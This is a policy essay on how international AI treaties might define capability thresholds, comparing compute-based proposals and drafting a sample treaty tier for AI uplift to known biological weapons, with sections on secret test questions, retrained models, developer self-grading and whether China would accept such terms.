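Most drafters of AI treaties have avoided defining capabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold unspecified, and the other four base theirs on computing power. The strictest would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations and the two most permissive would ban it above 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference.

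The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. A coalition led by the United States and China would approve and monitor every training run above 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and a tier based on capability tests can only apply once the dangerous model exists. They therefore limit compute, because that limit can apply before training starts.

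Numerical limits also leave less room for argument. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their own proposed limits are also numerical, and they work together. Unmonitored groups of chips could have at most the power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone trying to reach 10²⁴ in secret would therefore have to wait that long or use a larger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

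The draft also refers to capabilities. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. Officials could also pause a permitted training run that showed "worrisome" capabilities, a term the draft does not define. Under a milder proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits by national AI safety institutes, which could halt development if they found the risks unacceptable.

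*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closest to capability tiers. Its requirements become stricter as a system combines more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. But each property still needs a definition that two inspectors could apply the same way, and the absolute ban at the top depends on computing power. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above "a specified capability level". It treats pacing as a goal for domestic rules that might later become international. A treaty would still have to specify the level.

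Computing power does have an advantage as a basis for tiers, but a smaller one than it seems. As Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models show, a fixed compute threshold soon stops tracking capability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would produce what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues deal with this by also restricting research on algorithms, which would be far more intrusive than tracking chips. Counting operations inside another country's data centers is also difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on tools that do not yet work well enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

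Computing power could still do for an AI treaty what the 30-tonne declaration does for Schedule 3, and show inspectors which projects to examine.

### A sample tier for known biological weapons

Known biological weapons are the best subject for a trial draft because the companies' thresholds are most similar there. A definition might look like this, with placeholder figures that negotiators would have to settle.

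| Element | Draft |
|---|---|
| Actor | A person with a science or engineering degree, no practical experience with pathogens, $50,000 and six months |
| Baseline | The same person with a search engine and a stored library of 2021 textbooks, papers and web pages, but no generative AI |
| Harm floor | Weapons using agents on an annexed list, each able to kill more than 1,000 people in a plausible release |
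| Models to test | Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and any model that matches one already in the tier on an agreed general benchmark |
| Trigger | A version of the model that does not refuse scores above an agreed line on a sealed set of questions |
| Way out | A trial of laboratory tasks with harmless organisms shows, with 95% confidence, that the model raises the share of people who succeed by less than 15 percentage points |
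| Deciding body | Two national institutes, one from the developer's country and another drawn by lot; if they disagree, the model stays in the tier until the treaty's technical staff decide |
| Duty | Declare the model, protect its weights at RAND level 3, do not publish them, and offer the model to outsiders only with safeguards that testers could not defeat in an agreed number of hours |

The actor resembles Anthropic's, and the baseline takes its year from OpenAI and its exclusion of generative AI from Google DeepMind. A thousand deaths is the British government's figure for a catastrophe, and it falls between the 50 casualties in American state laws and the thousands OpenAI uses. This draft uses the figure to determine which agents go on the list. Assessors would not have to estimate how many people each new model could kill, just as a chemical inspector does not have to do so for a Schedule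 1 substance.

Under the draft, a model stays in the tier unless its developer can rule out an uplift of 15 points or more. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the 2021 library and 20% with the model, an uplift of 10 points. In a trial with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 20 points, so the model would stay in the tier. With 400 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between 5 and just under 15 points, and the model would leave the tier. A developer who is confident that a model is harmless can pay for the larger trial. The safeguards stay on in the meantime, so a slow study no longer delays them.

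The draft does fairly well on shared meaning, though academic degrees differ between countries and the institutes would probably need an entrance exam for volunteers. The trigger is a score on a particular day, which is about as definite as a quantity of chemicals, but somebody has to choose the threshold. If it were too low, every capable model would enter the tier and the expensive trial would become the real test. The duties are specific enough to enforce, except for RAND's level 3, which still describes a goal and would need its own list of controls.

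Checking compliance is the weak point. Inspectors could look at the security around the weights, and they could compare digital fingerprints of the tested weights and the weights in use to confirm that the company had not swapped in a different model. But they could not detect an undeclared model by taking samples in a data center. Finding one would depend on chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers, as it does in the compute proposals.

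Technical staff could replace worn-out questions on their own authority. States could change the list of agents through a procedure like the chemical treaty's, and reserve full amendment for the death toll, the 15 points and the duties. For emergencies, they might borrow a rule from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets the head of the technical body change a compute threshold at once if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. Russia's objection would have done much less harm under such a rule, provided that no single council member could veto the approval, but the draft gives each member that veto.

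### Secret questions

The test questions have to stay secret, because a developer could train a model on published ones and some would help a poisoner. But no government will readily accept a result from a test it has never seen. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, recommends that safety evaluations in the United States draw on agencies with classified information that might affect whether a model is safe to release. That makes sense for a national decision, but under a treaty Beijing would have only Washington's word that a Chinese model had failed.

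Rival states could each write half of the questions. The institutes would first try both halves on an old model with public weights, so that all parties could see whether the results were sensible, and then give both halves to every model. Comparing scores on the two halves would also help to expose leaks. If a Chinese model scored 80% on the Chinese half and 50% on the American half, while models from other countries scored about the same on both, the other parties would suspect that someone had given the Chinese questions to the company. A few scientists from each side would still have to read the other's questions about pathogens, which security agencies might refuse to allow.

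### Models that change after classification

Unlike a chemical, a model can change after an inspector has assessed it. Its developer can retrain it the following week, connect it to new tools or sell it to someone who will. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for further training, at a tenth of the limit for new models, partly because people already have the weights of many older models and nobody can take them back.

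A capability treaty could cover families of models, much as the schedules list families of chemicals. If a developer modified a model in the tier, the new model would get the same grade until a test showed otherwise. For models just below the tier, a fixed amount of extra training or a new set of tools would trigger another test. This would work reasonably well for a company that keeps its weights private, because it can withdraw or restrict a model that receives a higher grade.

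If assessors discovered a year after a model's weights were published that it belonged in the tier, nobody could enforce the treaty's restrictions on every copy. States could require a wider safety margin before publication, for example by prohibiting it if the trial showed an uplift above 5 points instead of 15. That rule would most affect countries whose developers release open models, such as China.

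### Developers grading themselves

Both the chemical treaty and INES start with self-reporting. Companies declare their chemicals to a national office, and Japan graded Fukushima itself, through an agency of the ministry responsible for industry. Self-reporting is tolerable when someone else can check the result. Other countries could measure radiation from Fukushima with their own instruments, but they have no comparable way to measure the capabilities of a model on a company's servers.

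ARI argues that, without outside assurance, AI safety depends on "developer-made promises". It also wants companies to send the American government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, and to report important changes within four business days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance that range from short audits of one system to continuous verification designed to catch deception. A treaty among rivals would need assurance near the top of that range. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that outsiders can audit limits on frontier development.

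If a developer found that its model exceeded the line, the model would enter the sample tier at once, but a low score from the developer would not keep the model out. Developers would therefore gain nothing from a lenient test. They could still be tempted to avoid testing, so the draft also requires tests of any model that passes a compute threshold or matches a listed model on a general benchmark.

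### Would China accept terms drafted by American companies?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if that is right, China could want restraint and still reject an American standard for measuring it. A definition that began in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would look like an attempt to write a competitor's product plans into international law.

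The Novichok listing is moderately encouraging because it shows that governments can accept a rival's text when some of their own is included. Russia's mission in the Netherlands had denounced the Western proposal as politically motivated, but Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia changed its position once other states accepted its own additions. ChemLinked, a service that follows chemical regulation, reported that China's industry ministry published a revised national list for comment on January 9, 2020, about six weeks after the vote. However, neither Russia nor China was giving up a profitable industry.

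For AI, that would mean letting Chinese institutes help write the tier from the start. There would be common ground on biology, where the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already draws a red line. Chinese officials might ask for the tier to account for where people use a model, as their own guidance does. Negotiators could accommodate this by grading the model on capability alone and varying the duties by use, as the chemical treaty does when it applies different rules to a kilogram and a tonne of the same substance.

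Beijing might care more about who controls later changes than about the original text. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each large training run, and each country can veto the technical body's decisions. China would not need to fear that Washington could change the threshold alone. Other states would have less say, although the draft allows the council to admit more members. An Indian or Brazilian developer could need approval from two foreign governments, each with its own AI companies, before training a large model.

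It also matters whether domestic rules come before a treaty. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States could begin with domestic rules and expand them later. They add that this would also slow Chinese developers, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable. American regulators would gain experience applying a tier before negotiations began. But by then, American companies would have built their tests and safeguards around the domestic version, and Chinese negotiators would be asking them to redo that work.
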